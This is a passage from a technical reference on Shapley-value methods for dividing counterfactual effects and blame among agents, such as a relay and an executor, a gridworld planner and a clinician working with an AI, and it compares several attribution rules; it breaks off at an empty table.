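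The Shapley value assigns the whole tot-ASE to actor 2 and nothing to the planner or actor 1. The three agents form eight coalitions, which have only two values between them. If we count only the random penalties, every coalition that contains actor 2 is worth −82.5, which is the agents' entire part of the effect, and every other coalition is worth 0.

Two of these coalitions show why the planner scores zero. When the planner is the only member, it tells actor 2 to go to the green location, but actor 2 repeats its recorded moves to the pink one. When actor 2 is the only member, the planner tells it to go to the pink location, but actor 2 walks to the green one. Actor 2's moves are fixed in both cases, so the instruction makes no difference.

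Triantafyllou and colleagues attribute the two zeros to different mechanisms. Actor 1 doesn't respond to what actor 2 does. The planner does respond, but it can't change the environment directly.

### Agents that work only through others

The planner's zero follows from the definition of the fixed-action game and would be the same for any penalties or routes. To prove this, split each state $S_t$ into a physical part $W_t$, such as positions and objects, and a message part $M_t$, such as the current instructions. Suppose agent $j$ can change the messages but not the physical part, and the outcome depends only on the physical part:

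$$W_{t+1} = f(W_t, \mathbf{A}_{-j,t}, U_{t+1}), \qquad Y = g(W_{t_Y}).$$

Here $\mathbf{A}_{-j,t}$ stands for the actions of every agent except $j$. Neither equation includes the messages, though they may influence these actions in an ordinary run.

Take any coalition $S$ without $j$ and fix the noise. The game sets each other agent's later actions either to the ones stored from the counterfactual run or to the recorded ones, whatever messages that agent receives. If $j$ joins the coalition, its own actions change and the messages may change with them, but $\mathbf{A}_{-j,t}$ stays the same at every step, so $W_t$ and $Y$ do too. This is true for all noise values and therefore on average, so $j$'s marginal contribution to $S$ is zero. Since this applies to every $S$, $j$ is a null player, and its score is zero by the invariance axiom.

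In the relay example, the message $p$ doesn't appear in $Y = 10e + 4x + 6ex$, so the relay scored 0 and the executor scored 10. If the operator's choice passed through five relays in a row, all five would score 0 and the executor would still score 10.

The proof holds however much the zero-scoring agent affects the outcome. If the relay had kept sending 0 after the operator chose 1, the outcome would have been 4 instead of 20.

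An agent that also affects the outcome directly loses credit in the same way. Suppose the relay's signal directly adds 1 to the outcome, so that $Y = 10e + 4x + 6ex + p$. The relay alone is worth 1, the executor alone 10 and both together 11, so their scores are 1 and 10. The relay's score omits everything it achieved by influencing the executor. This may be more misleading than a zero, since a reader who would question a zero might accept a small positive score as the relay's full influence.

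Wang, Wiens and Lundberg (2020), in *Shapley Flow*, object to the same kind of zero in explanations of prediction models. In their example, a model predicts whether a pavement is slippery from the season, the rain, the sprinkler and the pavement's wetness, but uses only the sprinkler and the wetness directly. Methods that vary each input separately give the season no importance, even though a different season would change the rain and the sprinkler, and through them the prediction. They warn that this zero could mislead a user.

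Whether the zero is an error depends on the question. Raskutti, Sankaran and Ye (2026), in *Null importance*, describe a chain in which $X$ determines $M$ and $M$ determines $Y$. Changing $X$ changes $Y$, so $X$ is a real cause. But once $M$ is known, $X$ adds no information about $Y$, so a method that holds $M$ fixed will rate $X$ as irrelevant. They treat these as answers to different scientific questions. The fixed-action game tests only whether the planner's instructions matter when the actors' moves are already settled, not whether they matter when the actors are free to respond. A planner does gain credit in *Who Gets the Reward & Who Gets the Blame?* (2025), which uses a game where a fixed baseline policy replaces every agent outside the coalition.

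### Agents that do the same thing either way

Actor 1's score of zero has a simpler proof. Suppose agent $j$'s counterfactual later actions equal its recorded ones for every set of noise values that fits the record. When $j$ joins a coalition, the analyst replaces its recorded actions with identical ones. The replay doesn't change, so $j$'s marginal contribution is zero in every coalition.

Actor 1 meets this condition because its network receives only its own instruction, its position and the colour of the object it carries, and actor 2's choice of object changes none of these. But actor 1 still delivers a pink object in the recorded run and earns half of the 360 the two actors receive for their deliveries. Its zero means it contributes nothing to the difference between the two runs, though it can still contribute a great deal to both.

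The same zero can describe very different kinds of conduct. Suppose a changed treatment alters a patient's readings, and three members of staff carry on exactly as before:

- A pharmacist is preparing medicine for another ward, and nothing she does could affect this patient.
- A nurse studies the new readings and correctly decides to leave the drip as it is.
- A doctor should have responded to the readings but never looked at them.

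All three are null players because the game contains no information about attention or duty. Blaming the doctor requires a standard for what she should have done.

In *It Pays to Brag?*, Doron-Arad and Mossel (2026) prove a related result about credit for intellectual work. Under Shapley's axioms, someone whose contribution would have mattered only if the creator had taken a different route gets no credit for the route actually taken.

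### One system, two sets of zeros

Which agent scores zero can depend on how the analyst describes the actions. In the sepsis simulator, a clinician who trusts the AI completely scores zero because her action counts as "accept" in both runs, even if the AI recommends ventilation in one and vasopressors in the other.

Suppose the analyst instead records which treatment the clinician gives. Everyone behaves as before, but the clinician's recorded actions now differ between the runs whenever the AI's recommendations do. Those recommendations can reach the patient only through her, so the AI has the same role as the relay.

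| Description of the clinician's action | Clinician's share of the agents' part | AI's share |
|---|---|---|
| Accept or override | 0% | 100% |
| Treatment given | 100% | 0% |

The table covers the case where the clinician trusts the AI completely and the action being studied is the clinician's. With the second description, the AI would score zero at every level of trust, because its recommendations would never affect the patient directly. Triantafyllou and colleagues report that the AI's share grows as the clinician's trust rises. This trend therefore depends on how they describe the actions.

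Their choice is reasonable for an auditor who wants to know whose judgement selected the treatments, since accepting a recommendation leaves the selection to the AI. A hospital that holds the prescriber responsible for every drug would have reason to prefer the other description. The four axioms don't determine which description to use, because the Shapley value satisfies all of them in both games.

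The gridworld has the same ambiguity. If the analyst described actor 2's later behaviour as "follow the instruction" instead of as a series of moves, actor 2 would do the same thing in both runs. The planner's instructions would then determine the moves, and the planner would receive the whole tot-ASE.

### When contributions cancel

As mentioned in the first section, an agent can also score zero without being a null player. Suppose a patient needs one dose of a drug, and a double dose is as deadly as none. In the recorded run, neither of two doctors gives the drug and the patient dies. After an alternative treatment, both doctors would have given it. With the recorded treatment restored, the game is as follows:

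| Who gives the drug | Result | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | Patient dies | 0 |
| First doctor only | Patient survives | 1 |
| Second doctor only | Patient survives | 1 |
| Both | Patient dies | 0 |

Each doctor adds 1 when joining first and subtracts 1 when joining second, so the average is zero for both. Yet either could have saved the patient by giving the drug alone.

Now suppose the alternative treatment would have allowed the patient to survive the double dose. The TCFE is then 1 and the tot-ASE is 0, so the method attributes the whole effect to the patient's condition. An auditor who looked only at the scores might conclude that the doctors' actions didn't matter.

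An influential agent can score zero only if it does harm in some coalition. The Shapley formula gives every marginal contribution a positive weight, so if none of the contributions is negative, their average is zero only when all of them are zero. In a game where adding a member never lowers the value, a zero score therefore identifies a null player. A zero score for agent-specific effects doesn't guarantee this, because an action that helps in one situation may do harm in another.

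Raskutti and colleagues make the same point about Shapley values that measure the effects of interventions on a model's inputs. They add that they know of no work on these values that gives a general condition ruling out cancellation or shows that cancellation is common.

Near-cancellation is probably a bigger practical concern than exact cancellation, because it doesn't require the numbers to match exactly and the resulting score looks like an ordinary small contribution. If 4% of patients survived a double dose, for example, each doctor's score would be 0.02 instead of 0, which is hardly a better description of a doctor who could certainly have saved the patient.

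Effects can also cancel before the Shapley value is computed, because each coalition's value is an average over noise samples. Suppose an actor's new route gains 10 in half of the replays and loses 10 in the other half, whatever the other agents do. The actor's marginal contribution is then zero in every coalition, which makes it a null player even though its choice of route changes the result of every replay.

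### Being the source of an effect

In the second gridworld experiment, the planner tells actor 2 to pick up the green object. Actor 2 obeys and then makes the same moves as in the first experiment, so the total effect is the same. The two sampled runs printed in the paper have different total rewards, 199.0 and 209.0, only because two of actor 2's random penalties were smaller in the second run.

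The decomposition is very different. All of the effect now goes to actor 2's response, and the planner again gets nothing. The paper's reward table and recorded run imply the following values for the random penalties, without discounting later ones:

| | Actor 2 picks up green unprompted | Planner tells actor 2 to pick up green |
|---|---|---|
| Total effect | 48.75 | 48.75 |
| Actor 2's score | −82.5 | 48.75 |
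| Planner's score | 0 | 0 |
| Actor 1's score | 0 | 0 |
| States' part | 131.25 | 0 |

Actor 2 picks up the same object and takes the same route in both counterfactual runs, but its score changes sign. In the first experiment, the pickup is the studied action, so the game restores the pink object and then sends actor 2 along the green route. In the second experiment, the pickup is one of actor 2's later actions, so the object and the route change together.

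In the second experiment, the whole effect of 48.75 comes from the planner's new instruction. The TCFE measures what that instruction would have achieved, while the Shapley scores show which agents' later actions transmit the effect to the outcome. An agent can be both source and transmitter, like actor 2 in the first experiment, whose choice of object led it to change its route. The planner in the second experiment is only the source, so an auditor who reports its score of zero should also report that its instruction produced the effect.

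This distinction affects how the scores can be used to assign blame, and Triantafyllou and colleagues hope the scores will support judgements of accountability. They calculate the clinician's blame as 73.5% by adding her share of the agents' part to the states' part. They leave out the AI's share because she may not have been able to foresee its response.

If the planner's new instruction had made the run worse, the same sum would still be zero plus zero, and the planner would get no blame for the instruction. But the reason for leaving out other agents' responses doesn't apply here. The actors were trained to follow instructions, so anyone who tells one to pick up a green object can expect it to do so. The reduction in blame should therefore depend on how predictable the responses were, which the scores don't measure.

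### Finding the reason for a zero

An auditor can usually use three checks to find out why an agent scored zero. If she has computed the scores exactly, the first two require no new replays.

| Reason for the zero | Do the agent's later actions change? | Marginal contributions |
|---|---|---|
| It does the same thing either way | No | All zero |
| It works only through others | Yes | All zero |
| Its contributions cancel | Yes | Some positive, some negative |

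She should first compare the agent's stored counterfactual actions with its recorded ones in every noise sample. If they always match, the agent did not respond. For an agent that acts partly at random, 100 matching samples are strong evidence but not proof, since the actions could differ in up to about 3% of replays (at 95% confidence). She should also check whether the description of the actions hides a difference, as it does for a clinician who accepts every recommendation.

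If the actions do differ, the next step is to check the marginal contributions. A mix of positive and negative values indicates cancellation. If all of them are zero, the agent may work only through others. Other possible explanations include a switch between two equally good drugs, or effects that average out across the noise samples, which the outcomes of individual replays will reveal.

The last check is to intervene on the agent directly and let everyone else respond. This distinguishes an agent like the relay from one that only switched between equivalent drugs. Blocking the relay's response in the counterfactual run lowers the outcome from 20 to 4, a loss of 16. Introducing the response into the recorded run makes the executor act and raises the outcome from 0 to 10. The two effects differ by 6, which is the interaction between the operator's choice and the executor's action, so the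 auditor should say which intervention she used.

In the first gridworld experiment, blocking the planner's response means that the planner still sends actor 2 to the pink location after actor 2 has picked up the green object. If actor 2 obeyed, it would carry the green object along the recorded route. By this measure, the planner's change of instruction saved the 228.75 that the states-first order credits to the later actions, even though the planner's score is zero.

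An agent that did not respond is harder to test because neither run contains a different action to try, so the auditor has to choose one. For instance, she could make actor 1 pick up and deliver the yellow object, which would reduce its delivery reward from 180 to 90. This would show that actor 1 can affect the outcome, but not that it should have acted differently when actor 2 changed objects.

Adding the results of these interventions to the Shapley scores would count part of the same change twice. Blocking the relay causes a loss of 16 because it also stops the executor's action, which the executor's score of 10 already counts.

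## Giving credit to agents that act only through others

The relay gets zero credit in the fixed-action game because the executor's action is set in advance. An auditor who wants to credit the relay can apply the same Shapley formula to a game in which the executor can react to the relay's signal, which gives the relay a share.

### A game in which agents react

In the response game, the alternative action stays in place in every replay. Coalition members follow their own policies and react to what they see, using the noise inferred from the record. All other agents repeat their recorded actions. If $Y_{a,C}$ is the outcome when only the members of $C$ may react, the worth of $C$ is

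$$v_R(C) = \mathbb{E}[Y_{a,C} \mid \tau] - \mathbb{E}[Y_{a,\emptyset} \mid \tau].$$

The game and all calculations with it are this reference's own. In the relay example, the operator chooses 1 throughout:

| Who may react | Relay sends | Executor does | Outcome | Worth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 0 | 0 | 4 | 0 |
| Relay | 1 | 0 | 4 | 0 |
| Executor | 0 | 0 | 4 | 0 |
| Both | 1 | 1 | 20 | 16 |

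Neither agent achieves anything alone. The relay's 1 has no effect if the executor repeats its recorded 0, and an executor that is free to react still receives the recorded 0. Whichever agent joins first adds nothing and the second adds 16, so each scores 8 on average over the two orders.

The scores sum to 16 instead of 10 because the operator's 1 stays in place, so they include the interaction of 6. In general, the response game divides the TCFE minus the SSE, which is the agents' part under the states-first order. It can't divide the 10, because if the analyst restored the operator's 0, the agents would see nothing new and every coalition would be worth 0.

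The relay gets credit only when the executor can react to it, so the larger total alone does not help the relay. Suppose the analyst keeps the operator's 1 but inserts the agents' counterfactual actions directly, instead of letting the agents react. The outcome is then 20 if the executor's action changes and 4 otherwise, so the executor gets 16 and the relay gets 0.

The response game also gives the gridworld planner a score. The next table includes only the random penalties. It assumes that actor 2 obeys the planner's delivery instruction and takes the same route whichever object it carries. This may not be exactly true, since the actor's network also receives the object's colour.

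| | Actor 2 picks up green unprompted | Planner tells actor 2 to pick up green |
|---|---|---|
| Planner, fixed-action game | 0 | 0 |
| Actor 2, fixed-action game | −82.5 | 48.75 |
| Planner, response game | 114.4 | 114.4 |
| Actor 2, response game | 114.4 | −65.6 |
| States' part, response game | −180 | 0 |

In the unprompted case, avoiding the pink cells requires both a new instruction from the planner and an actor that follows it, so the two share the 228.75 equally. When the planner orders the pickup, actor 2 gets a negative score even though it follows every instruction. If only the actor reacts, it picks up the green object while the planner still sends it over the pink cells, which results in a loss of 180. The Shapley average assigns half of that hypothetical loss to the actor, although the planner prevented it.

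### Relays without judgement

The relay in the example scores 8, as much as the executor. It would get that score whether it were a cable with no choice about what to send or a manager who studied the message and decided to pass it on, because the game represents only the executor's need for the signal.

If a second relay is added between the first and the executor, all three agents must react before the outcome changes, so each scores 16/3, or about 5.33. With $k$ relays, each agent scores $16/(k+1)$. With nine relays, the executor scores 1.6, although it still receives the same signal, takes the same action and produces the same outcome.

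This dilution follows from the symmetry and efficiency axioms. When the effect depends on every member of a chain, the members have identical marginal contributions, so symmetry requires equal scores and efficiency requires them to sum to 16. Any rule that satisfies both axioms in this game must give each member less as the chain gets longer. The fixed-action game avoids dilution only because its relays are null players, and adding a null player leaves everyone else's Shapley value unchanged.

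An organisation could exploit this by splitting a department's single relay into two formal steps, which would raise the department's share of the 16 from half to two thirds. An auditor can prevent this by treating each department as one player, or by counting components that have no choice as part of the environment. If the cable is left out in this way, the executor gets all 16. Either remedy is reasonable, but the auditor has to choose the players before computing anything, and that choice can matter more than the averaging.

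The response game also credits backups that nobody used. Suppose a changed treatment would have led the AI to prescribe a life-saving drug, and the clinician would have prescribed it an hour later if the AI hadn't. In the full counterfactual run, the AI prescribes the drug and the clinician does nothing new. If the drug works under either treatment, the fixed-action game gives the AI 1 and the clinician 0. In the response game, the clinician alone would also have saved the patient, so each gets 1/2. This equal split is useful for assessing how well protected the patient was, but a poor account of who would have acted.

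This approach is also harder to carry out, because each coalition creates different situations and the analyst has to query its members again instead of reusing stored actions. With three agents, the gridworld's language model would have to act in four of the eight coalitions. It would also have to act in situations that occur in neither the recorded run nor the full counterfactual one, where a model of an agent is least likely to be accurate.

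### Do the objections to path-specific effects return?

Each coalition's value in the response game comes from a path-specific effect. Fixing the outsiders' actions deactivates every link into those actions, but the studied action can still influence the outcome by all other routes. The objections that led Triantafyllou and colleagues to define agent-specific effects could therefore also apply here.

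A clinician who watches only the patient's condition no longer scores zero, because the alternative treatment changes the patient's readings and she can react to them. A clinician who accepts every recommendation gets no credit for a better drug that the AI chose, because subtracting the outcome where nobody reacts removes the drug's direct benefit.

The third objection, about the lost exchange between the clinician and the AI, still partly applies. When only the clinician may react in the response game, the AI repeats its old suggestions and she reacts to those. They have their full exchange only when both are in the coalition. Her score therefore averages one number that leaves the exchange out and one that includes it, and neither measures what she would have done in the real counterfactual run while the AI's contribution was held back.

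How the analyst describes the actions still matters, though less than before. When a clinician trusts the AI completely, the AI again gets all of the agents' part if her actions are "accept" or "override". If the analyst describes her actions as treatments, the clinician no longer gets all of it. She and the AI get half each, because the patient's treatment changes only if the AI makes a new recommendation and she follows it.

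### Keeping only some orders of arrival

Another possible repair keeps the game and changes the averaging. Frye, Rowat and Feige (2019), in *Asymmetric Shapley values*, propose this for explaining the predictions of machine-learning models, where the players are the model's input features. Their rule gives each order of arrival $\pi$ a weight $w(\pi)$, with the weights summing to 1:

$$\phi^{(w)}_j = \sum_\pi w(\pi)\,\bigl[v(P_\pi(j) \cup \{j\}) - v(P_\pi(j))\bigr].$$

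Here $P_\pi(j)$ is the set of players who arrive before $j$. Equal weights on all orders give the ordinary Shapley value. A "distal" weighting keeps only the orders in which causes come before their effects, and a "proximate" weighting keeps only those in which effects come before their causes. Both lose symmetry but still satisfy efficiency, linearity (the scores for a weighted sum of games are the same weighted sum of the games' scores) and the null-player condition.

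That last condition means the rule cannot help the relay in the fixed-action game. All the relay's marginal contributions are zero, and no weighting of zeros produces anything else. In the response game the weights matter a great deal:

| Order | Relay | Executor |
|---|---|---|
| Relay first | 0 | 16 |
| Executor first | 16 | 0 |
| Equal weights | 8 | 8 |

The distal order, with the relay first, gives all the credit to the executor. The ordering has the opposite effect in Frye and colleagues' main example. They trained a neural network on census data to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000, and placed age, sex, native country and race before features such as education and marital status. Sex had a fairly small ordinary Shapley value but the largest asymmetric one, because it helps predict several later features, including occupation and hours worked.

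The difference comes from how each game treats players outside the coalition. In the census example, learning a person's sex changes the expected values of the features that are still unknown, so an early feature gets credit for what it reveals about later ones. In the response game, the executor repeats its recorded action until it joins the coalition, so a relay that joins before the executor cannot influence it.

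The ordering can also give surprising results in its original setting. In *Theoretical Evaluation of Asymmetric Shapley Values for Root-Cause Analysis*, Kelen, Petreczky and colleagues (2023) measured how much each variable reduces the variance of a target when an analyst reveals the variables in a fixed order. Suppose $X_1$ and $X_2$ are independent standard normal variables and the target is $(2X_1 + 2X_2)^2$, which has variance 128. Knowing $X_1$ removes 32 of this variance and learning $X_2$ next removes the other 96, so $X_2$ gets three times the credit even though the two variables play identical roles. If the target is instead the product $X_1X_2$, knowing $X_1$ alone leaves the expected target at zero, so $X_2$ gets all the credit.

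Kelen and colleagues distinguish two reasons why variables may interact. When variables carry redundant information, each predicts much of the same thing, and it is sensible to place the root cause first so that it gets the credit for the shared part. In a "complex interaction", the variables predict more together than the sum of what they predict separately, and whichever comes last gets the credit for the extra. They conclude that asymmetric Shapley values are not always reliable for finding root causes. The relay and the executor are an extreme case of complex interaction, because each is worth nothing alone and together they are worth 16.

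They remedy this by using generalised additive models, which add up separate functions of single variables, and they prove a condition under which the asymmetric scores of these models behave as intended. A data analyst can choose a simpler prediction model to get clearer explanations, but an auditor studying a recorded run can't replace the patient or the agents with additive models without changing the question.

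### Letting everyone outside the coalition react

Heskes, Claassen and colleagues (2020), in *Causal Shapley Values*, leave the averaging alone and change the game in a different way. For a prediction model $f$ with features $\mathbf{X}$, a coalition's worth is

$$v(S) = \mathbb{E}[f(\mathbf{X}) \mid do(\mathbf{X}_S = \mathbf{x}_S)].$$

The analyst sets the features in $S$ to their actual values, and the remaining features respond as they would in the real world. Setting a feature differs from observing it. *cc-Shapley* (Martin and Haufe, 2026) gives the example of a patient who ate breakfast before a blood glucose test. If the analyst treats a high reading as an observation, learning that breakfast was rich in carbohydrates makes diabetes less likely, because the food helps explain the reading. Ordinary Shapley values then make the meal seem to protect against diabetes. Frye and colleagues'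 values also rely on observations, but a counterfactual replay avoids this problem because it sets actions by intervention.

Applied to the relay example, this approach reverses the roles in the response game. The analyst restores the operator's recorded 0 and inserts the coalition members' counterfactual actions, while everyone outside the coalition reacts. If the relay sends 1, the executor reacts and the outcome is 10. If the executor does 1, the outcome is also 10, and inserting both actions adds nothing more. Each agent therefore scores 5. (This adaptation to agents is again this reference's own.)

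The scores sum to 10, so an auditor can credit the relay without giving up the agents-first split in the decomposition theorem. The planner in the gridworld also gets a share. When actor 2 picks up the green object unprompted, the planner and actor 2 each receive half of the −82.5, assuming actor 2 would follow the new instruction along the same route with a pink object.

Heskes and colleagues also split each marginal contribution into a direct and an indirect effect. The direct effect is the change from inserting a feature's value while the features outside the coalition behave as before. The indirect effect is the further change when those features respond. The relay and the executor both score 5, but the relay's score is entirely indirect and the executor's is entirely direct. The split therefore distinguishes an agent that acts through others from one that acts on the outcome itself.

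Their own chain has the same structure. The season affects the temperature, and a linear model predicts bicycle rentals from temperature alone. A method that treats the features as independent gives the season nothing, while causal Shapley values give it half of the effect it has through temperature. If the analyst keeps only the order with the season first, the season gets all of that effect. The same approach would give the relay 10 and the executor 0, whereas putting the relay first in the response game gives the relay nothing. So knowing that a method puts root causes first isn't enough to tell which end of a chain will get more credit.

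Heskes and colleagues warn that a fixed order can change scores even when the features don't influence each other. For example, suppose a model has two independent binary features and outputs 1 when exactly one of them is 1. When the output is 1, each feature scores 1/4. Adding a causal link of zero strength from the first feature to the second doesn't change the system, but the asymmetric scores become 0 and 1/2.

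Causal Shapley values are symmetric and efficient, so they are still subject to dilution. With a second relay, any one of the three counterfactual actions is enough to produce the 10, so each agent gets 10/3. Wang and colleagues make the general objection that a feature loses importance merely because the graph also includes variables it influences.

### Scoring the links

Their alternative, Shapley Flow, gives credit to the links of a causal graph instead of its nodes. Updating a link passes one variable's current value to the next variable, which uses the old value until then. The algorithm puts each node's outgoing links in a random order and follows them from the source, finishing one route before starting the next. Whenever it reaches the outcome, it credits the resulting change to every link on the route. It then averages each link's credit over the orders.

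In the relay example, the operator's choice has two outgoing links, one straight to the outcome and one to the relay.

| Order | Credit to the direct link | Credit to each link in the relay chain |
|---|---|---|
| Direct link first | 4 | 16 |
| Relay chain first | 10 | 10 |
| Average | 7 | 13 |

Each of the three links in the chain (operator to relay, relay to executor, executor to outcome) gets 13. These averages also match the Shapley split between state transitions and later actions. A second relay would add another link with 13 and leave all the other scores unchanged.

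The links avoid it because they don't share one total. If an auditor cuts the graph anywhere between the operator and the outcome, the links she cuts carry 20 in all, 7 on the direct link and 13 on the chain. At each intermediary, inflow equals outflow. But adding the scores of successive links counts the same effect repeatedly. For example, if each node's score is the sum of its outgoing links' scores, the operator has 20, the relay 13 and the executor 13, for a total of 46. The auditor can say that 13 passed through the relay, but she can't treat that amount as the relay's share of the 20.

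Wang and colleagues show the benefit of Shapley Flow on health data from 9,932 people, using a model that predicts survival. For one person, treating the inputs as independent gave age a score of 0.10, which misses its influence through blood pressure. Asymmetric Shapley values gave age 0.16 but gave systolic and diastolic pressure nothing, because all their credit went to nodes further upstream. Shapley Flow showed both the direct and the indirect influences. It also recovered both without error in a separate check with linear models, but that check is easy to pass because linear models have no interactions and the order of the links doesn't matter.

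Singal, Michailidis and Ng (2021) introduced a related rule, the recursive Shapley value, in *Flow-based Attribution in Graphical Models*, and Singal and Michailidis (2024) developed it further in *Axiomatic effect propagation in structural causal models*. The rule first assigns the total to the sources of the change. It then divides each node's amount among its outgoing links according to how much of that amount would remain if some of them hadn't passed the change on. In the relay example, the direct link alone would carry 4, the chain alone 10 and both together 20. The Shapley values are again 7 for the direct link and 13 for the chain, and the 13 passes unchanged through the relay and the executor.

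When the equations are linear, the recursive rule gives the intuitive answer. In one of Singal and Michailidis' examples, a change raises the outcome by 10: 5 directly, 2 through one intermediary and 3 through another. The rule assigns exactly these amounts to the links. In another example, which is nonlinear, the outcome is the product of a cause and an intermediary that copies it. The natural direct and indirect effects are both zero, as with Pearl's drug and aspirin, although the total effect is 1. The recursive rule assigns 1/2 to each route.

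In *Feature Attribution in Directed Acyclic Graphs Using Edge Intervention*, Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026) object that flow methods treat intermediaries as if they only pass on effects from upstream. A person's blood pressure, for example, depends partly on age but also varies for other reasons, and that variation deserves separate credit. Their method, DAG-SHAP, therefore scores links, updating each node's incoming links before its outgoing ones. Each update carries through to everything downstream, and a node's score is the sum of its outgoing links' scores.

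Their numerical example is less convincing than the objection. $X_1$ is random between 0 and 1, $X_2$ is $X_1$ plus its own noise in the same range, and the outcome is the larger of the two. For $X_1 = 1$ and $X_2 = 2$, they report scores of 3/2 and 1/2 and argue that $X_1$ should get more because it also influences $X_2$. But they start from an outcome of 0 and average over $X_2$'s noise only once $X_1$ is set, which credits $X_1$ with half a point of $X_2$'s noise. Both features score 1/2 if the noise is averaged from the beginning, and both score 1 if it is held at 0 until $X_2$ is set.

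The objection doesn't apply to a TCFE. Both replays use the same noise, so anything peculiar to an intermediary is the same in both and can't explain the difference between them. On the relay chain, DAG-SHAP gives the operator all 20 and the other two agents nothing, because they only pass on a change that the operator started.

The flow methods are harder to apply to long runs than to this chain. With two agents, an effect can pass from one state to the next by three routes, through either agent's action or directly. Ten transitions therefore have only 50 links but 59,049 paths, and Shapley Flow's search follows every path for every order it samples. Updating only some of the links also combines the patient's old readings with new treatments, or new readings with old treatments. Triantafyllou and colleagues avoid such artificial sequences by intervening only on actions. For now, link scores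 seem most useful in short chains of command, or after the analyst has grouped a long run into a few stages.

### Matching the rule to the question

The scores for the relay and the executor differ so much because the rules measure different things. An auditor should therefore decide which question to answer before looking at any scores.

| Question | Rule | Relay | Executor | What the scores sum to |
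|---|---|---|---|---|
| What would each agent's changed actions have achieved with the studied action undone and everyone else's actions fixed? | Shapley value of the fixed-action game | 0 | 10 | 10 |
| How much depended on each agent being free to react to the studied action? | Shapley value of the response game | 8 | 8 | 16 |
| What did each agent's freedom to react add, in an order chosen beforehand? | Asymmetric Shapley value of the response game, relay first | 0 | 16 | 16 |
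| What would each agent's changed actions have achieved if the others could react to them? | Causal Shapley value | 5, all indirect | 5, all direct | 10 |
| How much of the effect passed through each agent? | Shapley Flow or recursive Shapley value | 13 | 13 | 20 across any cut, not across agents |
| Where did the change start? | DAG-SHAP | 0 | 0 | 20, all to the operator |

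## Judging agents that failed to respond

Suppose an operator can choose a harmful action or a safe one, and a supervisor can override the harmful one. The outcome is 10 if the operator chooses safely or the supervisor overrides, and 0 otherwise. In the recorded run, the operator chooses the harmful action and the supervisor lets it through, as she always does.

The TCFE of the safe choice is 10, and none of it passes through the supervisor. She does nothing in either run, which makes her a null player. The other rules from the previous section don't help, because they all compare what she did with what she would have done, and she does nothing even when she is free to react. An auditor who suspects her of neglect has to compare what she did with what she should have done.

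*Blameworthiness in Strategic Games* (Naumov and Tao, 2018) starts from the principle of alternative possibilities, under which an agent or group is to blame for an outcome if it occurred and they had a strategy that would have prevented it. Both the operator and the supervisor meet this condition. But each could have gained the full 10, so blaming each for that amount adds up to 20 when only 10 was lost.

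### The blame game

Triantafyllou, Singla and Radanovic (2021), in *On Blame Attribution for Accountable Multi-Agent Sequential Decision Making*, turn this into a coalition game. Let $J(\pi)$ be the expected return when the agents follow the policies $\pi$, and let $\pi^b$ be the policies they actually follow. The value of a coalition $S$ is

$$\Delta_S = J(\pi^*_S, \pi^b_{-S}) - J(\pi^b),$$

where $\pi^*_S$ is the best joint policy for the members of $S$ when everyone else keeps their actual policy. The agents outside $S$ can still react to what they see, but they react as they always do.

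| Who acts optimally | Return | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 0 | 0 |
| Operator | 10 | 10 |
| Supervisor | 10 | 10 |
| Both | 10 | 10 |

Whoever joins first adds 10 and the other adds nothing, so the Shapley value gives each of them 5. The supervisor gets half the blame even though no effect passed through her.

The game also distinguishes between the three members of staff who carried on as before when a patient's readings changed. The pharmacist gets zero blame because she could not have affected the patient. The doctor who never looked at the readings gets blame if a better response would have helped. The nurse who correctly left the drip alone adds nothing by herself, but she can still receive blame if a better joint plan included a different decision from her.

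Adding a member never lowers a coalition's value, because the new member can always keep its old policy. In the fixed-action game, an influential agent can have a Shapley value of zero because its positive and negative contributions cancel. That cannot happen here, so a zero means that the agent could not have improved the return in any coalition.

### Two conditions the Shapley value breaks

Triantafyllou, Singla and Radanovic prove that the Shapley value is the only rule for this game that satisfies efficiency, symmetry and contribution monotonicity. It also satisfies invariance and "validity", which requires that the total blame never exceed the total loss. It violates two other conditions they consider. With $\beta_i$ for agent $i$'s blame, these are:

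- Rationality: no group receives more blame than it could have gained by itself, so $\sum_{i \in S} \beta_i \leq \Delta_S$ for every $S$.
- Performance monotonicity: if an agent switches to a policy with an equal or higher return while the others keep theirs, its blame does not rise.

The Shapley value violates rationality in one of their experiments. Four agents with weights 1, 2, 3 and 4 each choose 0 or 1 at every step. The team earns a reward if the weights of those choosing 1 add up to at least a threshold, and a penalty otherwise. All four always choose 0. With a threshold of 7, no agent can improve the outcome alone, so rationality would require zero blame for everyone, but the Shapley value still distributes the whole loss. By this reference's calculation, the agent with weight 4 gets 7/12 of it, the agent with weight 3 gets 3/12, and the others get 1/12 each.

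Violating rationality doesn't seem to be a serious fault. Under this condition, agents aren't blamed for what they could not have fixed alone, but this also means that nobody is blamed when a repair needs two people.

The second violation is more troubling. In the paper's counterexample, two agents each choose 0, 1 or 2. The return is 0 if both choose 0. It is 2 if one chooses 2 and the other chooses 0 or 2, and 0.9 otherwise. Agent 2 chooses 0 throughout.

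| | Agent 1 chooses 0 | Agent 1 chooses 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Return | 0 | 0.9 |
| Possible gain by agent 1 alone | 2 | 1.1 |
| Possible gain by agent 2 alone | 2 | 0 |
| Possible gain by both | 2 | 1.1 |
| Agent 1's blame | 1 | 1.1 |
| Agent 2's blame | 1 | 0 |

Agent 1's switch improves the return but raises agent 1's blame. Before the switch, either agent could have fixed the problem, so they shared the blame. Afterwards only agent 1 can fix it, so it gets all the blame for the smaller loss. Symmetry, efficiency and invariance already determine these amounts, so no rule can satisfy those three conditions and performance monotonicity together.

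A gridworld experiment tests the same condition with an actual supervisor. An operator steers a figure across a map where some cells carry a penalty, and a supervisor can override its moves for a small penalty. The supervisor plans its overrides using a model of the operator, and the researchers vary that model's accuracy. A rule that rewards good supervision should assign the supervisor the least blame when the model is correct. The Shapley value did not, so the supervisor could sometimes reduce its blame by using an inaccurate model.

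### Other ways to divide the loss

Triantafyllou and colleagues compare four alternatives:

- Marginal contribution blames each agent for what it could have gained alone, $\beta_i = \Delta_i$.
- Max-efficient rationality assigns as much blame as possible without breaking rationality.
- The Banzhaf index averages marginal contributions as the Shapley value does, but gives every coalition the same weight.
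- Average participation divides each coalition's value equally among its "pivotal" members, those who add something to at least one coalition, and then averages over all non-empty coalitions.

The four-agent experiment shows how much they differ. The thresholds 1, 7, 9 and 10 require at least one, two, three and four agents to change, respectively. The percentages below were calculated for this reference from the published weights, and they agree with the pattern the paper reports.

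| Agents that must change | Shapley value | Marginal contribution | Max-efficient rationality | Banzhaf index | Average participation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
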